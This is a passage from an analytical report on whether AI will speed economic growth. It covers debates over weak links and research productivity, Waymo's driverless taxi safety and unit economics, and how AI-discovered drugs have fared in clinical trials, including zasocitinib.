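There is also evidence from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers rose only from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1, because as computing became cheaper, people used far more of it but spent a smaller share of their money on it. If AI follows the same path, its users could gain enormously while the owners of data centres receive a shrinking share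 of income.

Automation still matters a lot in the model. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in US total factor productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. Growth comes from giving machines more of the work, and it speeds up only when few weak links remain. If AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth in their simulation reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

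These dates depend on shaky inputs. Jones and Tonetti call their measure of past automation "heroic" because they got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and slow automation. It forecasts yearly growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario.

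In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the gap between economists' and AI executives' forecasts to weak links. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. An AI agent that runs its own research could take over some of those decisions, so this weak link may be easier for AI to remove than the ones in a laboratory or a clinic.

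### Is research itself getting harder?

The sceptical argument also assumes that the remaining problems are harder than the ones people have already solved. The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers.

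The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35 per cent a year, for nearly half a century. But keeping up that pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year.

Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US regulator approved each year. From 1970 to 2014, research effort rose ninefold while the number of approvals showed little trend. Research productivity fell to an eleventh of its starting level by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth. Over the whole period, it fell by an average of 3.5 per cent a year.

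They also estimated how many years of life medical progress saved for each published clinical trial. Each cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from about 16 to less than one. The size of the decline depends on how they measure research effort: cancer research productivity fell by a factor of 4.8 when they counted only trials, but by a factor of 1.2 when they counted all cancer publications.

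Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in Arab News, cites the chip finding in arguing that internet-connected PCs brought no leap in discovery. He says chips now need "orders of magnitude" more researchers, although 18-fold is a little more than one order of magnitude. It is also unclear how fast research productivity would have fallen without computers, which chip designers depend on.

Falling research productivity could even strengthen the case for AI. If AI worked as well as extra researchers, a tenfold increase in research effort would offset about 33 years of decline at the rate seen in chips. That assumption is doubtful in medicine, where much of the spending pays for trials that a language model can't run.

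Guzey, Rischel and colleagues dispute the measure in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), showing that the chip result depends on what counts as one idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also consider it inconsistent that Bloom and colleagues measured added years of life for medicine instead of percentage growth.

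Bloom and colleagues replied that their finding is about exponential growth, which has no natural unit of ideas. They argued that if even linear progress takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be harder still. The unit also matters less to an investor than to a growth theorist. A drug company cares how much it spends per approved drug, and that cost has risen regardless of how ideas are defined.

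In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, finds that US total factor productivity has risen by a roughly constant amount each year since 1947, about 2.45 per cent of its 1947 level. That amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so he thinks growth appears to have slowed because people expect it to be exponential. But research spending grew enormously over those years, so each year's gain still cost more than the one before.

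Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise dividing this year's growth by this year's number of researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that may raise productivity for many years, so today's growth partly reflects research done long ago.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US companies' patents to their research spending and found that patents per dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1 per cent rise in a company's research spending went with 0.26 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent more at the end. Companies whose patents grew faster also kept raising their sales per worker faster. Other factors slowed growth after 2002, whether or not companies were inventing.

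Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that the return on an extra dollar of research in US manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. They conclude that inventions must now go out of date faster because rivals are better at replacing them. One of their examples is the spreadsheet program VisiCalc, which appeared in 1979, soon faced more than 18 rivals, and lost its market lead to Lotus after 1983. On this view, companies still find valuable ideas but have less time to profit from them.

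Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas "might just be harder to sell". That fits the sceptics' complaint about productising better than a shortage of ideas does, and extra intelligence would help less with selling ideas than with finding them. None of these replies overturns the finding for drugs. Fort and colleagues and Ando and colleagues study companies in general, and Ando and colleagues themselves list drug development among the areas where people have discussed a decline.

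### Can intelligence find ways round the limits?

Amodei accepts most of these obstacles but still reaches an optimistic conclusion. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, meaning how much an extra unit of one input adds when the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He proposes applying this idea to intelligence, and lists what might limit its returns: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some systems, legal and human constraints, and the laws of physics.

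He thinks these limits will hold back even a very intelligent AI at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them over time. For instance, it could develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, design instruments that collect the missing data, or make clinical trials cheaper or less necessary. In the ten-year project, this would shorten the seven years not spent on design. Halving those years would save 3.5 years, more than eliminating design altogether.

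His main evidence comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries are independent of one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

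Some advances could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in late 2023. A smarter AI might have removed much of the 25-year delay before the discovery, but probably less of the 11 years that followed. Working on many discoveries at once doesn't shorten the wait for each one, and each resulting drug needs separate funding for trials.

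Amodei's forecast assumes an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls his predictions guesses, and his company sells AI. Some readers think he is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic on the forum LessWrong complains that he gives no reason for AI to stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will limit the effect.

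He and the weak-links economists disagree more about how long this takes than about how it works. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth takes off once machines can do the last essential tasks. The timing matters to AI investors because if AI needs ten years to find ways round slow experiments and trials, the chips companies are buying in 2026 will probably be obsolete before the gains arrive, and investors will have to pay for at least one more generation.

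## Is autonomous driving becoming a profitable business?

Autonomous driving has come closer to profitability than any other hard problem on the sceptics' list. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, sells several hundred thousand rides a week. Each car probably earns more than it costs to run, but the fleet is far too small to cover the company's engineering and expansion costs.

### From research project to taxi service

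Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) recounts that Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, well before the deep-learning boom. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In 2018, Waymo announced a plan to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day. It opened a fully driverless service to the public only in October 2020, in part of Phoenix.

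Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a less accurate forecast in 2019, when he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat.

Several rivals gave up. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. California had suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

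Waymo survived largely because Alphabet kept funding it. *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, a page on a personal research site, reports that Waymo has raised about $27 billion. That includes $13 billion from Alphabet in February 2026 and excludes what Google spent in the project's early years. To earn the same overall return as someone who had invested only in Waymo, an investor who had put equal sums into Waymo, Argo, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, and lost everything on the other three, would need four times as much from each dollar in Waymo.

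### Why the rare cases took so long

A car that can handle an ordinary commute will still meet new situations if it drives far enough, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand or a driver cutting across three lanes of a freeway. Each kind of event is rare, but there are a great many kinds. The developer has to make the car handle them safely and then show that it does.

The earlier calculation found that a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used a slightly lower US death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million.

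That distance is enough only if nobody dies. A test that allows for one death takes about 435 million miles. The developer has to choose that test in advance, because extending a failed test makes it too easy to pass, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. After a serious failure, the developer may therefore have to change the system and start again.

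The distance is far longer for a car that is only slightly better than people. Suppose its true death rate is 20 per cent lower, and human drivers would have *D* deaths over the test distance. The car will have about 0.8*D*, with a typical random variation of √(0.8*D*). To be 95 per cent confident that the car is safer, the gap of 0.2*D* must be at least 1.645 times that variation:

0.2*D* ≥ 1.645 × √(0.8*D*), so *D* ≥ 54

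People drive about 5 billion miles for every 54 deaths, which is the figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes from RAND.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove autonomous cars safe before release. Waymo responded by opening in small areas and doing most of its testing in simulation, which now covers tens of billions of miles. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), replaying recorded traffic was not enough, because the recorded cars don't respond to the test car. In Waymo's simulator, other cars react when the test car brakes or swerves.

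Waymo also chose costly equipment. Its cars combine cameras with radar, which works in heavy rain and fog, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They also store detailed maps, so the onboard computer can use more of its processing power for what is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

Waymo's cars still get remote help from people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state regulator data showing 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is one for every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, so by this measure the cars did not become more independent.

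### What AI does in the car

Waymo's early cars used many small models, including one for spotting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. The company has since moved to a few large models and borrowed much of the method from language models. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the venture capital firm a16z that the movements of cars and people in a scene form sequences "not unlike sentences".

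*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Waymo. The model represents movement with a fixed set of small steps, as a language model represents text with words. It receives five seconds of a traffic scene and predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users, one step at a time. The researchers trained versions of different sizes on 447,000 hours of human driving.

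Errors fell smoothly as computing power increased, as they do for language models. The larger models also drove better in simulations where other traffic reacted. But for the same amount of computing, the ideal language model was about 50 times larger than the ideal driving model. The researchers suspect that driving models need more data to learn uncommon situations, which would make collecting miles more important for driving than collecting text is for chatbots.

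A general model has a smaller role. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges sensor readings and a slower vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. Waymo trained the vision-language model using Gemini, Google's general model. If a vehicle is burning beside an open lane, the fast component may detect room to pass, while the vision-language model can suggest turning round. Waymo says such models judge space poorly and are too slow to control the car. A separate layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it.

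This evidence partly supports the sceptics' fourth premise. The methods behind language models have improved autonomous driving, but it still relies mostly on specialised models, which needed years of driving data that no chatbot company had.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on a shorter route to autonomous driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, told Axios that such systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard. Waymo benefits if regulators and the public believe him, because its lead depends on its own, longer route.

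Some evidence points the other way. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model that reasons about causes before planning a path. It planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version without this reasoning, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters in simulation. It also responded in 99 milliseconds during road tests, so reasoning need not be too slow for driving. These gains are useful, but they don't show that a newcomer could skip most of the testing.

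### How often the cars crash

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

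Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while Waymo had about three. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. Deaths alone are hard to compare because only about three would be expected at the national rate.

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The result has been stable, though. A study by Waymo's researchers found an 80 per cent reduction after only 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

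The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. It covers four cities and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles against 4.06 for people, or 68 per cent fewer. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small.

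The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would do better against Waymo than the average human driver does. The cities in Waymo's comparison also get little snow, so Denver, where Waymo opened in September, will be a harder test.

### Cities, rides and empty miles

Hong reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities, up from six metropolitan areas in February. Waymo has at least 3,800 cars, more than 2,100 of them in California (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

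California publishes the only detailed ride data. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter, 3 per cent fewer than in the second. After a weak July and August, September was the best month on record, with 1.53 million rides. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

Meanwhile the cars drove 33.3 million miles, 18 per cent more than in the previous quarter. They had no rider aboard for 47.9 per cent of those miles, up from 41.1 per cent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars were preparing new areas, or that the freeway pause had left them badly placed. The first explanation would worry an investor most, but the data cannot show which of the three are right.

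If cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, Waymo gives about 7.4 million rides a quarter, or about 560,000 a week. Herger's estimate of 4 million a month looks too high, because California has over half the fleet and its busiest month had only 1.53 million rides. Waymo's target was a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division with several businesses. In the third quarter, the division's revenue rose 8 per cent to $372 million, and its operating loss grew to $2.05 billion from $1.43 billion a year earlier. If the average fare was $18, as estimated on the personal research site, Waymo's rides brought in about $133 million of that revenue.

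### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla's robotaxi service is far smaller than Waymo's. *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026) counts about 34 cars in mid-2026 and describes the fleet as shrinking, though the count comes from a small website. Tesla's advantage would be cost, because it relies on cameras alone and already mass-produces cars. Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one.

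China has larger rivals. Baidu, best known for its search engine, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest cars in Guangzhou each averaged 23 orders and earned about 299 yuan ($42) a day, enough to cover each car's own costs. A Waymo car gives a similar number of rides but takes in about nine times as much because American fares are much higher, though the Chinese figures are a year old.

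These companies' crash records cannot be compared with Waymo's. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because mileage was not available for any other operator (Carrier Management, 2026).

### What one car earns

Waymo doesn't publish its costs per car, so the following estimate combines California's data with assumptions.

| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per car per day | 21 | California's rides divided by 2,100 cars |
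| Miles per car per day | 172 | California's miles divided by 2,100 cars |
| Average fare | $18 | Estimate from a weak source |
| Car and sensors | $100,000, lasting four years | Assumption |
| Electricity, tyres, repairs, insurance | 35 cents a mile | Assumption |
| Cleaning, charging, parking | $60 a day | Assumption |
| Remote help, customer support, card fees | $2 a ride | Assumption |

The car takes in $378 a day from 21 rides at $18 each. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, the formula used earlier for data centres converts the car's price to $86 a day. Driving costs $60, the depot $60 and rider costs are $42. These total about $249, leaving $129 a day, or roughly $47,000 a year. If each ride still required about eight miles of driving, the car would break even at about 11 rides a day.

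Remote assistance is probably a small part of the cost of a ride. There are about four stops per 100 rides. If each takes five minutes of a worker's time at $40 an hour, the cost is about 13 cents a ride. Even if workers spend three-quarters of their shifts waiting, it is only about 53 cents.

The result depends heavily on the fare and on how many of the miles carry riders.

| Change to the estimate | Left over per car per day |
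|---|---|
| No change | $129 |
| Fare falls to $12 | $3 |
| Car costs $200,000 | $43 |
| Car costs $50,000 | $173 |
| 15 rides a day, same mileage | $33 |
| Riders aboard for 70% of miles instead of 52% | $247 |

Waymo is trying to lower the cost of its cars. Its new van, the Ojai, has fewer sensors than the Jaguars it is replacing. All riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could use it from August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

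### Costly scale-up or thin margins?

On these figures, 3,800 cars would earn about $180 million a year before paying for engineers, expansion into new cities or head office. Other Bets is losing money at an annual rate of $8.2 billion. Assuming Waymo accounts for half of that loss, it would need about 87,000 more cars to break even.

An optimist would say this is the cost of expansion. The same software can drive 3,800 cars or 90,000, so the engineering cost per car should fall sharply as the fleet grows. In October, Waymo also took its first loan, $5 billion from a group that included PIMCO and Blackstone. Lenders gain nothing extra if a company does very well, so they care mainly about whether it can repay, although Alphabet's backing may have reassured them more than Waymo's taxi fares did.

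In the less hopeful reading, Waymo's technology works but the company earns little. Waymo saves the driver's pay, but it has to pay for the cars, cleaning and refuelling that ride-hailing drivers cover themselves. Riders can also compare apps and take the cheapest car. A bigger fleet shortens waiting times only within its own city, so this is a much weaker advantage than Facebook's network of friends.

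Some of Waymo's customers seem to have come from existing services. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that the data company Gridwise found Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other causes may have contributed. If Waymo is mainly competing for existing trips, human drivers' prices limit what it can charge, and competition from other robotaxis would push fares lower.

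Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion in February. A 10 per cent annual return on that sum would require $12.6 billion in profit. About 267,000 cars earning $47,000 each would produce that much before engineering costs. They would give about 2 billion rides a year, and Uber handled more than 13 billion trips and deliveries in 2025, so the market is large enough. At a $12 fare, however, each car would earn only about $1,200 a year, and no realistic fleet would earn enough to justify the valuation.

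Fares will depend partly on whether Waymo is right that there is no shortcut to building driverless cars. If rivals also need fifteen years and billions of dollars, few will follow, and Waymo may keep its prices high for a long time. If a single neural network and a set of cheap cameras are enough, passengers will get most of the benefit, as they did from the two rival bridges. Fares in the first American city where two large driverless fleets compete would be an early sign.

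## Has AI made it cheaper or likelier to get a drug approved?

AI has made it quicker and cheaper to find a molecule worth testing, and the drugs it helps design probably pass the first safety trial more often. Nobody has yet shown that these drugs are more likely to work in patients, which is where most candidates fail. By November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved no AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

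### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs work by binding to a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Researchers choose the target, look for a molecule that binds to it, refine the molecule, and test it in cells and animals. The drug is then tested in people in three phases. Phase I checks safety and dose, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II gives the first real evidence of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The company then applies to the regulator for approval.

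| Stage | People tested | Usual time | Cost of one attempt | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | None | 2.5–6 years | about $14m | about 50% |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | None | about 1 year | about $5m | about 70% |
| Phase I | 20–100 | Several months | about $4m | 40–81% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | about $13m | 29–58% |
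| Phase III and approval | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years, plus the regulator's review | $20m, often far more | 25–57% |

The trial sizes and lengths come from the FDA, and the trial costs come from Santoro (2026) in the University of Chicago's ProMarket. The costs and success rates in the first two rows come from a 2010 study of drug research by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly, so those costs are in older dollars.

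Estimates of success rates vary widely because researchers count different drugs over different periods. A study summarised by Knowledge Portalia has the highest rates for Phases I and II, and puts the chance of getting from Phase I to approval at 26 per cent. Most estimates are far lower. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) gives roughly 10 per cent. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less than 5 per cent chance of passing all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average.

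Most of the cost of a new drug comes from failed drugs and the years investors wait for a return. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* that companies spent an average of $172.7 million on each successful drug between 2000 and 2018. Including spending on failed drugs raised the average to $515.8 million, and including the cost of capital raised it to $879.3 million. At 8.1 per cent a year, the rate used in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, a dollar spent eight years before approval costs investors about $1.86.

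*Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two higher estimates. Wouters and colleagues used public data, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, and found a median of $985 million. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data from ten large companies and found about $2.8 billion. Part of the difference may be that large companies' trials cost more.

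### Where AI comes in

*AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) describes how Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, divides drug discovery into three tasks: getting from a disease to a biological mechanism, from the mechanism to a drug, and from the drug to the right patients. AI can help with each by searching genetic and laboratory data for proteins that seem to drive a disease, proposing molecules that should bind to a protein, and predicting which patients will respond. Language-model agents can also suggest targets and new uses for old drugs, but their suggestions have to pass the same trials as any others.

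Most of the visible progress is in designing molecules. Databases list more than a million molecules known to act on a biological target, and a laboratory can quickly test whether a new one binds to its target. Santoro says Absci, a biotechnology company, can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, whereas older methods screened libraries of millions of compounds. Another company, Insilico Medicine, reports going from a chosen target to a candidate ready for safety tests in about eighteen months, for roughly $2.6 million. This usually takes four to six years according to Santoro, and two and a half to four according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

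Choosing the right target is harder, because a company usually learns whether it chose correctly only after patients take the drug. Many companies avoid the risk by working on targets they already trust. Koller found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

### What a higher success rate is worth

If one drug in ten that enters Phase I wins approval, a company has to pay for ten Phase I trials to get one approved drug. The expected cost per approval therefore divides each stage's cost by the chance of getting from the start of that stage to approval, and adds up the results. IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity* uses this method, which follows Paul and colleagues. IQVIA runs clinical trials and sells health data. For the three phases, the formula is

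*C* = *c*₁/(*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃) + *c*₂/(*p*₂*p*₃) + *c*₃/*p*₃

where *c* is the cost of a trial in each phase and *p* is the share of drugs that pass it. Suppose that 50 per cent of drugs pass Phase I, 40 per cent pass Phase II, and 50 per cent of the rest pass Phase III and win approval. The overall chance is then 10 per cent, in line with most estimates. With Santoro's trial costs, in millions of dollars,

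*C* = 4/0.10 + 13/0.20 + 20/0.50 = 40 + 65 + 40 = 145

The table changes one success rate at a time. It first raises Phase I success to 85 per cent, 1.7 times its starting level, and then raises Phase II success by the same factor.

| | Spent on Phase I | On Phase II | On Phase III | Total per approval | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40m | $65m | $40m | $145m | 10% |
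| Phase I success rises from 50% to 85% | $24m | $65m | $40m | $129m | 17% |
| Phase II success rises from 40% to 68% | $24m | $38m | $40m | $102m | 17% |

Raising the success rate in either Phase I or Phase II increases a drug's chance of approval to 17 per cent, but the Phase II improvement saves $43 million per approval, compared with $16 million for Phase I. Phase II saves more because the company then needs fewer trials in both phases for each approval. If more drugs pass Phase I instead, the company has to run a Phase II trial for each of them, and the same share fail there as before.

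The same proportional rise in Phase III would save more, about $60 million, because it would reduce the number of trials in every phase. But most studies find that Phase II has the lowest success rate, so it has the most room to improve.

The $145 million total is far below the published estimates because it covers one trial per phase and leaves out discovery, the regulator's review and the cost of capital. Paul and colleagues included every stage and estimated $873 million per approval before the cost of capital. In their model, halving the failure rate in Phase I would save 14 per cent of that sum, and halving it in Phase II would save about a third. Shaywitz reports a similar result from a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that he wrote with Andreas Bender and others. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development and found that those around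 Phase II had the largest effect.

Paul's figures also show that discovery costs more than it seems to. A company has to begin about 24 projects to get one approval, so finding and refining molecules costs about $219 million per approved drug, a quarter of the total. At an 11 per cent cost of capital, the share rises to 38 per cent, because companies spend this money at least nine years before the drug goes on sale. If AI made discovery free, it would save about as much as raising Phase II success from 34 to 54 per cent. AI has not done so, since chemists still have to make and test the molecules, but Santoro goes too far when he says that designing the molecule "was never the expensive part".

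### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The best-known evidence comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), an analysis linked to Boston Consulting Group. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished Phase I, 21 succeeded, or about 87 per cent, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 per cent. Only ten had Phase II results, and four of those succeeded.

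The Phase I result is hard to attribute to chance. With 21 successes in 24 trials, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 69 and 96 per cent, and that whole range is above the historical average. In Phase II, four successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent, so AI could have greatly raised or lowered the success rate without these trials showing it. If AI had raised the Phase II rate from 40 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 37 results to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase.

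A newer comparison from IQVIA's research institute reached similar results with better controls. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of AI programmes at small drug companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher share than at similar companies that didn't use AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. The institute checked that each programme used AI, which left a fairly small group.

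AI-discovered drugs have done as well as other drugs in Phase II. This is encouraging, because more of them should have failed there if AI were only helping weak drugs through Phase I. Santoro reports BCG's estimate that the chance of getting from Phase I to approval roughly doubles for AI-discovered drugs, from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent. The estimate assumes they do as well as other drugs in Phase III, which is still a guess.

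Industry-wide success rates did not change. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) also found that trials took longer in 2025 and that the gaps between them grew by three months. These delays may offset part of any time saved in discovery.

The data company PitchBook, whose analysis BioSpace reports, counted the same Phase II figure as an improvement because it compared AI's 40 per cent with an industry average of 29 per cent. The figure comes from ten trials, so the conclusion depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the result.

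### Are the drugs comparable?

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mainly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. This suggests that AI is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but has not yet improved the choice of targets. However, the AI drugs may have passed Phase I more easily for reasons unrelated to AI.

Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, say most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. That could explain part of the Phase I advantage. It also makes the Phase II result less impressive, because a drug aimed at a proven target should have a better-than-average chance of working.

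Jayatunga and colleagues also counted existing drugs for which AI had found a new use. People have often taken such drugs before, so their safety is partly known when Phase I begins. About half the studies were of cancer drugs, which have their own success rates. Companies also decide whether a drug moves on to the next phase, and a small company with one promising drug and impatient investors has more reason to continue than a large company with fifty drugs.

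The term "AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), from a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies, notes that the FDA does not record whether companies used AI to discover a drug. The label covers drugs for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule, as well as drugs for which it only sped up a conventional search. People can therefore make AI look more successful by using a broad definition, or less successful by leaving out the drugs that did well.

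Better evidence will take a while. According to a 2026 conference abstract cited by IntuitionLabs, 117 AI-enabled drugs and vaccines from 63 companies were in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I, but only eight had completed Phase II.

### Zasocitinib

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive the inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with the software company Schrödinger, and the Japanese drug company Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion.

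In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo. It also beat apremilast, an existing pill, according to Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026). Takeda then tested it directly against Sotyktu, another TYK2 pill, from Bristol Myers Squibb. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14 per cent on Sotyktu. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027.

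Headlines such as Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* and BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* present Takeda's psoriasis pill as an AI drug. Nimbus, which identified the compound in 2020, combined physics-based simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for it. The drug's target was already known.

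Approval would therefore be weak evidence about today's AI and almost none about language models. It would be stronger evidence that a better molecule for a known target can be worth a lot of money, which counts against Santoro's low opinion of molecule design. Some analysts expect yearly sales of up to $5 billion if regulators approve the drug for more diseases. Similar hopes for Sotyktu, which went on sale in 2022, have not come true so far, and it brought in $291 million in 2025.

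### Rentosertib

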